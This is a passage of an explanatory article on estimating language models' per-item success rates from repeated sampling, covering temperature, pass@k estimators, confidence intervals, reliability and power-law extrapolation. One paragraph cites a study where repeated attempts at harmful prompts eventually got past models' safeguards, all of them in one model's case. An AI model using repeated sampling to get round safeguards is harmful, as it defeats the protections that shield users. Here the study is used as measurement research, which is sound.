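# Per-item success rates from repeated sampling, and whether they hold when decoding settings change

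## What a per-item success rate is and what it depends on

A per-item success rate is the probability that a given language model solves a given item, meaning a single question, prompt or task, in one attempt. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model can solve an item on one attempt and miss it on the next. Researchers estimate the rate by giving the model the item many times and calculating the fraction of attempts that succeed. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed, the estimate is 0.30, and more attempts would make it more precise. Published benchmark scores are mostly averages over hundreds or thousands of items, so they don't show the per-item rates. A model that scores 50% might solve every item half the time, or it might always solve half the items and never solve the rest.

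Per-item success rates have several uses. Benchmark builders use them to look for broken questions. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, drew 50 answers per question from Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then read 18 questions that the model almost never got right even though its answers mostly agreed with one another, and found that eight had a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. Training teams use the rates to filter prompts, since a model that learns from the contrast between its good and bad attempts gains little from an item it always or never solves. Routing systems estimate each model's chance of answering an incoming question correctly and pick a cheap model when it is good enough. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities count how many attempts at a task, such as carrying out a network attack, succeed.

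### The definition

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, write the success rate as

$$s(\pi, q) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\mathbb{I}(\mathrm{parser}(a) = y^*)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the item, $y^*$ is the reference answer and $a$ is one response. The parser extracts a final answer from the response, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if that answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The decoding policy $\pi$ is the whole rule, including any randomness, by which the model turns a prompt into text. The expectation weights each possible response by its probability under the policy, so $s$ is the total probability of correct responses.

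An item's success rate is defined only for a particular policy $\pi$. Changing the policy, even with the same trained model, changes the probabilities of the responses and so generally changes the total probability of the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore use one symbol for the model's learned parameters and its sampling parameters together. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, write the rate as a function of one setting, the temperature $\tau$. This function, $P_q(\tau)$, is the item's temperature profile. A rate measured at one temperature is a single point on this curve, which assumes that the rest of the policy stays fixed.

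The success rate $s$ describes a single attempt. Papers also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and majority voting, which takes the most common of $k$ answers. For independent attempts under one policy, pass@k is $1-(1-s)^k$, so an item with a success rate of 0.2 has a pass@5 of about 0.67. The result of majority voting also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. With many votes, an item with a success rate of 0.3 is answered correctly if the wrong answers are spread over many values, but incorrectly if half of all attempts give the same wrong number.

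### From token probabilities to an attempt

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and temperature enters at that point. In the form that Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gives, the probability of token $v$ with logit $z_v$ at temperature $T$ is

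$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and so concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and moves probability toward unlikely tokens, while $T = 1$ leaves the model's own distribution alone. For a vocabulary of just three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives these probabilities (rounded):

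| Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The decoder draws one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next step. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a setting that acts on single tokens can change an item's success rate.

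As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Greedy decoding always chooses that token, so it produces the same response every time if there are no other sources of randomness. Each item's success rate under greedy decoding is then exactly 0 or 1, as Orly and colleagues note. A greedy benchmark score of 60% is an average of these zeros and ones, so it doesn't show which of the solved items the model nearly got wrong.

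Most systems also cut off unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the table above, top-k with $k=2$ keeps the first two tokens at every temperature, because dividing all logits by the same number doesn't change their order. Top-p with $p=0.9$ keeps those same two tokens at $T=1$, where they cover 0.91, but needs all three at $T=2$. The effect is much larger with a real vocabulary. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the median number of tokens top-p 0.9 kept at each step rose from 2 at temperature 1 to about 90,000 at temperature 2.

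That count depends on applying temperature before truncation. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) traces the code of one version of vLLM, a widely used engine for running models, which applies temperature, then top-k, then top-p, and then draws a token. The engine llama.cpp truncates first by default, so top-p keeps the same tokens at any temperature. "Temperature 1.5, top-p 0.9" therefore describes a different policy in each engine. The difference may matter little at ordinary temperatures. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) ran both orders at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, and accuracy changed by at most 4 points on the models in the main comparison. Those figures are averages over 50 items per task, so single items may have changed more.

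When a paper omits its decoding settings, readers can't assume standard ones, because none exist. In July 2026 La Rosa found a default temperature of 0.6 in the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp and 1.0 in the API references of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Mistral's model cards suggested 0.15. Recommendations can also combine several settings. For example, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) uses temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 for the Qwen3 models. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran each of their models at its own setting, from 0.2 for the Qwen2.5 coding models to 1.0 for GPT-OSS-20B. This is a sensible way to measure how models perform in use, but a difference between two models' success rates on an item could then come from the models, their settings or both.

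### The other conditions of an attempt

The policy includes the wording of the prompt and the inference software, as well as temperature and truncation. La Rosa cites a comparison of five inference frameworks in which benchmark scores changed with the framework even under greedy decoding.

A limit on answer length can lower an item's success rate by cutting off attempts that would have succeeded. La Rosa allowed 1,024 tokens per answer on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test. At temperature 0.7, OLMo-3-7B reached the limit on 47% of its attempts and Qwen3.5-9B on 29%. An attempt that stops there without a recognisable answer counts as wrong, though some of these would presumably have been correct with a higher limit. Lugoloobi and colleagues set the limit at 3,000 tokens for the Qwen2.5 mathematics models and 131,072 for GPT-OSS-20B.

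The success rate also depends on the grader. Grover told models to output only the final number of an arithmetic problem, then graded leniently by taking the first integer in the output. Under greedy decoding, Mixtral-8x7B produced a bare number about 59% of the time. A grader that required the requested format would have failed the other 41% even when the answer was correct, lowering the success rates without any change in the model.

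Reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate text a model writes before it answers, may be the setting with the largest effect for recent models. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B solved 40.0% of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition at low effort, 83.3% at medium and 93.3% at high. These scores are based on majority votes over five answers, not single attempts, but the increase from 12 solved problems to 28 almost certainly means that single-attempt success rates changed substantially on many problems.

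Effort is also sometimes the only such setting an outside user can change. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the company's API returns an error if a user sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default on Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Opus 5. Users choose an effort level instead, but Anthropic changed how many tokens each level corresponds to between those two models, so "high" on one isn't the same condition as "high" on the other. A table that a user posted to OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, indicates that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't allow sampling parameters either, though this is weaker evidence than company documentation. When a model is served this way, nobody outside the company can measure how an item's success rate changes with temperature.

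When a model uses tools, an attempt is a whole episode of work. The items in SWE-bench Verified are real software issues, and Roush and colleagues describe agents that issue tens to a few hundred commands and edits on each one. A single malformed command can end the episode, and the attempt succeeds if the finished patch passes the repository's tests. The available tools and the step limit (500 in one of their set-ups) are therefore as much a part of the policy as the temperature.

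### Difficulty for one model and difficulty across test takers

A success rate describes one test taker, a model under fixed settings, though it is often read as the item's difficulty. In testing, difficulty has an older meaning that refers to a population. In its simplest form, it is the share of test takers who get the item right. If that share is 0.30, three pupils in ten solve the item, and each of them might do so every time. A success rate of 0.30 means that the same model solves the item on three attempts in ten.

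Item response theory, a standard statistical framework in testing, separates the taker from the item. Its one-parameter version gives taker $l$, with ability $\theta_l$, this probability of solving item $i$, with difficulty $b_i$:

$$P(l \text{ solves } i) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta_l - b_i))}$$

For a single model under fixed settings, $\theta_l$ is a constant and $b_i$ is just the success rate on another scale, as Zhang and colleagues point out. With many takers, the formula implies that an item with a lower $b_i$ is easier for every taker, so the items must have the same order of difficulty for all of them. More elaborate versions relax this requirement. Zhang and colleagues object to pooled difficulty scores because a question that is easy for one model may be hard for another, and someone studying one model needs the difficulty for that model.

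There is some evidence that difficulty for people differs from difficulty for a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty scores calibrated on secondary-school students. At every effort level, those scores predicted GPT-OSS-20B's majority-vote successes less well than a simple classifier that used the model's internal activations. Difficulty may also change with a single model's decoding settings, so whether the same items are hard at temperature 0.2 and at temperature 1.0 has to be measured.

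### Repeatability, level stability and order stability

Success rates can be stable in three ways. They are repeatable if two measurements of the same model under the same settings agree, within the error expected from a finite number of attempts. They have level stability if each item's rate stays the same when the settings change. They have order stability if the ranking of items by difficulty stays the same when the settings change, even if the rates themselves change.

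Suppose a researcher measures three items twice at temperature 0.2 and twice at temperature 1.0, with 1,000 attempts each time and everything else held fixed. The numbers are invented.

| Item | T = 0.2, first run | T = 0.2, second run | T = 1.0, first run | T = 1.0, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
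| Average | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Repeatability holds, since no item's success rate differs by more than 0.01 between two runs at the same temperature. Level stability fails for all three items. Order stability also fails, because B is the hardest item at temperature 0.2 and C is the hardest at 1.0. If the researcher labels every item below 0.40 "hard", B gets the label at 0.2 and C gets it at 1.0, and rerunning at the same temperature would not change either result, however many times it was done. The benchmark average does not show these changes, because the gains and losses cancel.

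If every item's success rate stays the same when decoding settings change, the ranking of items does too, but the ranking can also stay the same when the rates change. If the three rates had gone from 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10, every rate would have changed but the ranking would not. Getting repeatable results at one setting doesn't guarantee that either the rates or the ranking will hold at another. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, because it gives the same result every time by construction, yet the resulting rates of 0 or 1 don't show what the rates are at temperature 1. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which measures run-to-run variation on LeetCode programming problems at temperature 0.3, therefore limits its figures to that configuration and recommends a pilot with repeated runs at the temperature the evaluator plans to use.

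## Estimating a success rate from a finite number of attempts

A success rate is a probability, so no finite number of attempts reveals it exactly. Suppose a model makes $n$ attempts at an item under fixed decoding settings and succeeds on $c$ of them. If the attempts are independent and the rate $s$ is the same for each one, the count $c$ has a binomial distribution:

$$P(c) = \binom{n}{c} s^c (1-s)^{n-c}$$

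The observed frequency $c/n$ then equals $s$ on average over repeated experiments. Its typical distance from $s$ in any one experiment, the standard error, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when each starts afresh from the same prompt, but the assumption fails when the model sees how its earlier attempts went. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes methods such as self-reflection and code repair guided by test results.

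At a true success rate of 0.1, the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.11 with 8 attempts and 0.027 with 128. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. With 8 attempts, the error is larger than the rate itself, and the observed rate can only change in steps of 0.125. The model gets no successes 43% of the time, one success 38% of the time, and two or more the remaining 19%, so the same item can have an observed rate of 0, 0.125 or 0.25 by chance.

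### Intervals near 0 and 1

Evaluators don't know $s$, so they usually substitute $c/n$ for it in the formula and report $c/n \pm 1.96$ standard errors as a 95% interval. This works well enough for moderate rates and many attempts. With 1 success in 8 attempts, however, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.35, and when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, it has zero width. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that an estimated error of zero doesn't establish that the true rate is 0 or 1.

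The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem by working directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper end is the success rate at which a count no higher than the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which a count at least as high would occur 2.5% of the time. For 1 success in 8, it runs from 0.003 to 0.53. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is somewhat wide as a result. A Bayesian alternative, the Jeffreys interval, takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters $c+\tfrac12$ and $n-c+\tfrac12$. Both are better than the shortcut for items that a model almost never or almost always solves.

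When there are no successes, the useful number is an upper bound. A model with rate $s$ fails all $n$ attempts with probability $(1-s)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $s$ gives

$$s_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Any higher rate would produce a run of $n$ failures less than 5% of the time.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.058 |
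| 128 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 |

The bound is close to $3/n$ except when $n$ is small. Eight failures out of eight are compatible with a model that solves the item nearly a third of the time, and it takes about 3,000 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 0.001. In a benchmark of 100 items that all had a true rate of 0.31, about five would show no successes in 8 attempts.

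How evaluators treat problems with no observed successes can matter even with very large samples. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) analysed public logs of 10,000 attempts per problem, drawn by Brown and colleagues. Llama-3-70B never solved 87 of the 140 problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks. If the success rates on those 87 are exactly 0, the model would fail to solve 71.3% of the 140 problems in 1,000 attempts each. If each rate is instead $(c+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, the posterior mean under a Jeffreys prior for $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the figure is 67.8%. Evaluators can't determine from the data which convention is right.

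### pass@k and its estimator

For a single item, pass@k is $1-(1-s)^k$, because $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-s)^k$. The simplest way to measure it is to make exactly $k$ attempts per item and record whether any succeeded. That yields only a 0 or a 1 for each item, which is a very noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead made 200 attempts on each of 164 Python problems and estimated pass@k for every $k$ up to 100. From $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, they calculate

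$$\widehat{\mathrm{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible choices of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. Any $k$ attempts picked without looking at their results are independent, so the probability that they all fail is $(1-s)^k$. The fraction averages over all such choices, so its expected value is also $(1-s)^k$, which makes the estimator unbiased. The estimator requires at least $k$ attempts.

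Suppose a model succeeds on 2 of 10 attempts and the evaluator wants pass@5. Of the $\binom{10}{5}=252$ ways to choose five attempts, $\binom{8}{5}=56$ contain only failures, so the estimate is $1-56/252=0.778$. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.2 for $p$ in the pass@k formula $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives $1-0.8^5=0.672$.

The plug-in value looks better here if the true rate is 0.2, because pass@5 is then 0.672. But an evaluator can't know that the observed frequency equals the true rate, so a fair comparison has to include the other counts the same item could have produced.

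| Successes in 10 | Probability if s = 0.2 | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.99 or higher |

The unbiased estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.672, while the plug-in estimates average 0.594. The plug-in estimates are too low on average because pass@k rises steeply at low success rates and then flattens, so a count below the expected value lowers the estimate more than a count equally far above it raises it. The gap shrinks as $n$ grows with $k$ fixed.

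An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single item. In the table, one fewer success moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0, and one more moves it to 0.778. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for large $n$, the standard error of the pass@k estimate is approximately $k(1-s)^{k-1}$ times that of the observed frequency. For $k=10$, this multiplier is only 0.02 at a success rate of $s=0.5$, where ten attempts almost always include a success, but about 9 at $s=0.01$. Pass@k estimates are therefore least certain for hard items, for which repeated attempts matter most. With 100 attempts at an item with $s=0.01$, the standard error of the pass@10 estimate is 0.09, about as large as the true pass@10 of 0.096.

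A model can have a high pass@k on a problem it rarely solves. Chen and colleagues' 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved one problem in only 0.5% of attempts, which gives a pass@100 of 39%. Milletarì and Kundu therefore also report the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed, $s^k$, as a measure of consistency. They compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks for agents. The average success rate rose in all five groups of tasks, but the 95% intervals for the difference in pass@5 and pass@20 included zero. They took this to suggest that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

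### Using the other items to improve an estimate

When a benchmark has many items, an evaluator can estimate from all the results which success rates are common, then use that to correct noisy single-item estimates. A convenient model for the rates is a Beta distribution, which has density proportional to $s^{\alpha-1}(1-s)^{\beta-1}$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When both parameters are below 1, the density is highest near 0 and 1, which suits a benchmark where a model solves many items nearly always and many others nearly never.

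If each rate comes from this distribution and each count is then binomial, the counts follow a Beta-binomial distribution. Kazdan and colleagues choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely. Their method works even if some items have more attempts than others. Once $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are known, the expected rate of an item with $c$ successes in $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{c+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta} = w\,\frac{c}{n} + (1-w)\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad w=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

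This is a weighted average of the item's own frequency and the mean over all items. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage because it pulls extreme frequencies toward the mean. If $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.9$, the mean rate is 0.4. An item with 0 successes in 5 attempts then gets an estimate of 0.09, and one with 5 successes gets 0.86. An item with 0 successes in 50 attempts gets 0.012, because its own frequency has nearly all the weight.

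Shrinkage reduces the average error over all items if the Beta distribution fits. It can make an individual estimate worse, for example by assigning 0.09 to an item whose true success rate is 0. When all items have the same number of attempts, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so it can't correct ranking errors caused by noise. It helps when some frequencies in the ranking come from 5 attempts and others from 50.

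### Reliability and the cap on prediction

How much of the difference between observed frequencies is real depends on how much the true rates vary. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measure this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is the correlation between the results of two attempts on the same randomly chosen item. If the true rates have mean $\mu$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}(s)$, then

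$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is 0 if every item has the same success rate, and 1 if the model always solves some items and never solves the rest. For a Beta distribution, $\rho = 1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, which is 0.4 in the example above.

That is a realistic value. Using logs from Brown and colleagues, Bay and Yearick estimated 0.47 for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K and 0.48 on the harder MATH problems. For Llama-3-70B, they estimated 0.41 on GSM8K and 0.61 on MATH. In a separate set of logs, Llama-3.2-1B had a value of 0.40 on 500 MATH problems. The variance of the observed frequencies cannot safely replace $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ in this calculation because it includes binomial noise. Bay and Yearick's estimator removes that noise by comparing the variation between items with the variation among attempts on the same item.

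The observed frequencies vary for two reasons: the true rates differ, and each frequency misses its true rate by chance. The true rates contribute a variance of $\rho\mu(1-\mu)$. Chance contributes the average of $s(1-s)/n$ over items, which works out to $(1-\rho)\mu(1-\mu)/n$. Reliability, $R$, is the share of the total variance that comes from the true rates:

$$R = \frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/n} = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

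It is also the expected correlation between the frequencies from two separate runs of $n$ attempts each. For Beta-distributed rates, it equals the weight $w$ in the shrinkage formula.

Reliability, $R$, limits how well anything can appear to predict an item's difficulty. Suppose a classifier reads an item and predicts the model's success rate on it. The chance errors in the observed frequencies average zero for every item, so they are uncorrelated with the prediction and only add variance that the classifier can't explain. The correlation between the predictions and the observed frequencies is therefore their correlation with the true rates multiplied by $\sqrt{R}$, so even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{R}$.

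| Attempts per item | Reliability at ρ = 0.4 | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A predictor that reaches a correlation of 0.80 with frequencies from five attempts would thus have a correlation of about 0.91 with the true rates. The gap between 0.91 and 1 is the predictor's own error, and the drop from 0.91 to 0.80 comes from error in the labels. With 50 attempts per item, the labels are reliable enough that a low correlation is almost entirely due to the predictor's error. The cap holds only if the predictor had no access to the attempts it is scored against. A classifier trained and tested on the same five attempts per item can memorise their chance errors and show a correlation above the cap.

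Reliability also depends on the set of items. Suppose a training team filters out items that a model solves too often or too rarely, and the remaining true rates are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The intraclass correlation is then only 0.013. Even with 50 attempts per item, reliability is 0.40 and the highest possible correlation is 0.63, the same as for a single attempt on the unfiltered benchmark. A study that reports a predictor's correlation on such a filtered set needs to report this maximum too.

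### Benchmark averages and single items

The intraclass correlation has another consequence, which is easy to misread. Bay and Yearick calculate that $n$ attempts per item are worth only

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent observations when the aim is to estimate a benchmark average. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$. With $\rho=0.4$, five attempts at an item are worth 1.9 observations and 10,000 are worth 2.5. The reason is that more attempts at one item say nothing about how hard other items are. Bay and Yearick accordingly recommend about $1/\rho$ attempts per item, or roughly two on the benchmarks they measured, and spending the rest of the budget on more items.

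The third or the hundredth attempt at an item still improves the estimate of that item's own success rate. Given that rate, the attempts are independent, so the standard error keeps falling as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Attempts at the same item are correlated only because they share its difficulty, which is what a per-item estimate is meant to find. Bay and Yearick say this too, and in measurements over repeated sessions they found almost no dependence between attempts beyond the shared difficulty.

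Milletarì and Kundu distinguish between an average success rate that describes the particular items in the benchmark and one that describes the larger population of similar items from which they were sampled. Only the standard error for the larger population has a floor that more attempts per item cannot lower. The following standard errors are for an invented benchmark of 500 items with a mean rate of 0.4 and an intraclass correlation of 0.4.

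| Attempts per item | One item with rate 0.4 | Average of these 500 items | Average of the population they represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.0076 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.069 | 0.0024 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.0008 | 0.014 |

Going from 5 attempts per item to 500 cuts the error by a factor of ten, both for one item's success rate and for the average over these 500 items. It barely changes the error in the estimated average for the wider population. More items would reduce that error. With 2,500 attempts in total, trying each of 2,500 items once gives an error of 0.010, compared with 0.016 for trying each of 500 items five times.

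On real benchmarks too, more attempts per question reduce the standard error only up to a limit. On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues report a standard error for Llama 3.1 8B of 0.95 percentage points from one greedy answer per question and 0.68 points from 50 sampled answers, a reduction of less than a third. Treating every attempt as a separate item hides this limit by making the standard error too small. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, it gave a standard error of 0.025 instead of the correct 0.073.

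### Why coverage follows a power law

Pass@k averaged over a benchmark is often called coverage, the expected share of items that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single item, the probability of having no success decays exponentially with $k$. If the item's success rate is 0.1, this probability halves about every seven attempts. On many benchmarks, though, the average failure rate falls only as a power of $k$, so each halving requires multiplying the number of attempts by a constant factor.

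Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to items with success rates near zero. After $k$ attempts, the model has probably solved most items with rates well above $1/k$ and few with rates well below it. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of items with rates below $1/k$. If that share shrinks as a power of $1/k$, so does the average failure rate, even though the failure rate on each item falls exponentially.

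Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. Let the density of success rates near zero be $A s^{\alpha-1}$, with $A$ and $\alpha$ positive. When $k$ is large, only small rates contribute to the average failure, and for these $(1-s)^k$ is close to $e^{-ks}$. Substituting $z=ks$ gives

$$1-\mathrm{pass@}k \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-ks} A s^{\alpha-1}\,ds = \frac{A}{k^{\alpha}}\int_0^\infty e^{-z} z^{\alpha-1}\,dz = A\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,k^{-\alpha}$$

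Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, so the last integral is a constant. A Beta distribution has this form near zero, with the same $\alpha$. In the running example $\alpha$ is 0.6, so each halving of the failure rate takes about 3.2 times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if coverage follows a power law, so does the density of success rates near zero.

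Their data agree with this account. They used logs of Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and of several commercial and open models on 159 harmful prompts, where "success" meant getting past the model's safeguards. Every item followed an exponential curve. The averages followed power laws, except for Llama 3 8B on the harmful prompts, where failure fell faster. Every prompt succeeded against that model within the available attempts, so there was no group of prompts with extremely low success rates to slow the fall in average failure.

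According to Meir and colleagues, $\alpha$ is below 1 more often than not. In that case, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen item is infinite in the model, because a few nearly impossible items dominate the average. Meir and colleagues prove that trying each unsolved item once and moving on is then a better way to solve as many items as possible than persisting with one item until it is solved.

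### Extrapolating to more attempts than were made

Evaluators often want pass@k for a $k$ much larger than the number of attempts they can run. The result then depends on the items with the lowest success rates, which are the rates they have measured worst. Suppose 20 items show no success in 100 attempts each. If their true rates are 0.005, nearly all of them will be solved within 1,000 attempts. If the rates are 0.00001, each item has only about a 1% chance of being solved. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the data show how many items fall in this lowest group but not what their rates are.

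Singh and Singh prove that the distribution of success counts from $n$ attempts per item determines average pass@k up to $k=n$, but in general not beyond, even with infinitely many items. For example, suppose $n=1$ and half of all attempts succeed. Every item might have a success rate of 0.5, which gives a pass@2 of 0.75, or half the items might have a rate of 1 and the rest a rate of 0, which gives a pass@2 of 0.5. One attempt per item can't distinguish these cases. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair of distributions with identical expected counts for 64 attempts per item. As $k$ grows, the average failure rate falls as a power law under one distribution and eventually falls exponentially under the other.

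To see how much this matters in practice, they treated the success frequencies from Brown and colleagues' 10,000 attempts as the true rates. They then asked which average failure rates at $k=1{,}000$ would be compatible with the counts from 16 or 64 attempts per item, assuming no noise in the distribution of counts.

| Benchmark and model | Failure at k = 1,000 | Range compatible with 16 attempts | Range compatible with 64 attempts |
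|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.067 | 0.0009 to 0.168 | 0.066 to 0.068 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.031 | 0.00003 to 0.076 | 0.031 to 0.032 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.0021 | 0.0021 to 0.0048 | 0.0021 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 0.713 | 0.503 to 0.775 | 0.713 |

For Llama-3-70B on MATH, the upper end of the range from 16 attempts is about 2,600 times the lower end. The ranges from 64 attempts are encouragingly narrow, but they are a best case. A real benchmark of 100 to 150 items adds sampling noise to the counts, and the ranges assume that the 10,000-attempt frequencies are the true rates.

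A single forecast for more than $n$ attempts therefore needs an assumption about the distribution of success rates near zero. The common method plots failure against $k$ on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line, which assumes a power law. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on the plot all come from the same attempts and have unequal errors, and that the power law may only hold at values of $k$ beyond the plot. They fit a Beta-binomial distribution instead. Using 10,000 attempts in total, spread over all the items of a dataset, their forecasts came much closer to results from 10,000 attempts per item than the straight-line forecasts did.

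The Beta assumption can also fail badly. Singh and Singh fitted a Beta distribution to the counts that 64 attempts per item would give on GSM8K. It predicted a failure rate of 0.00001 at $k=1{,}000$, while the estimate from the full data was 0.0021. Nearly all of the remaining failure came from one problem, which Llama-3-70B had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. The model had solved every other problem in more than 20% of attempts, so no smooth curve fitted to those easier problems could have predicted the hard one. On MATH, the same method overestimated failure rates by 33% and 43%.

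Kazdan and colleagues propose giving more attempts to the items that look hardest, because items with success rates of 0.25 and 0.75 are both almost certain to be solved at large $k$. This is sensible, though most of their evidence for this part of the method comes from simulated data. The approach would have directed attempts to the one hard GSM8K problem, but an evaluator would still have needed about 2,300 attempts at it for a 95% chance of seeing one success.

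## Measuring the same model twice under the same settings

If an item's success rate is 0.5 and an evaluator makes 256 attempts on each of two days, binomial error alone typically makes the two observed frequencies differ by about four percentage points. A much larger difference would suggest that the rate itself had changed, for example because the provider updated the model in between.

### How far the rate moves between sessions

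Bay and Yearick checked whether per-problem success rates shifted between sessions, using logs that Beeching and colleagues had released on Hugging Face. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had attempted each of 500 MATH problems 256 times in each of five separate sessions, at temperature 0.8 and top-p 1.0, which cuts off no tokens. For each problem, Bay and Yearick compared the spread of the five success frequencies with the spread expected from binomial noise alone. The excess corresponded to an intraclass correlation of 0.0007 (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0009).

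The correlation of 0.0007 measures how much more alike two attempts at one problem are when they come from the same session, whereas the same model's benchmark-wide correlation of 0.40 reflects how much the problems vary in difficulty. A correlation of 0.0007 implies that an item's success rate shifts from session to session with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0007\,s(1-s)}$, which is at most 0.013. The binomial standard error for 256 attempts at a success rate of 0.5 is 0.031, and adding the shift raises it only to 0.034. The shift would be as large as the binomial standard error only after about 1,400 attempts in one session. Beyond that, starting a new session would be better than continuing the old one.

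The evidence comes from one small model, one benchmark and one temperature. Still, I would expect near-zero movement when the model is fixed and every attempt is a fresh random draw, so I would be surprised if other models run this way behaved very differently.

### Why "hard" labels change when rates don't

Training teams that filter prompts by success rate are in effect labelling them. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeating the measurement gives the same labels. They started from a paper by Yulin Chen, He He and Chen Zhao on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers software can check. Chen, He and Zhao had used the term "unlearnable" for a group of hard prompts that the model occasionally solved but hardly improved on.

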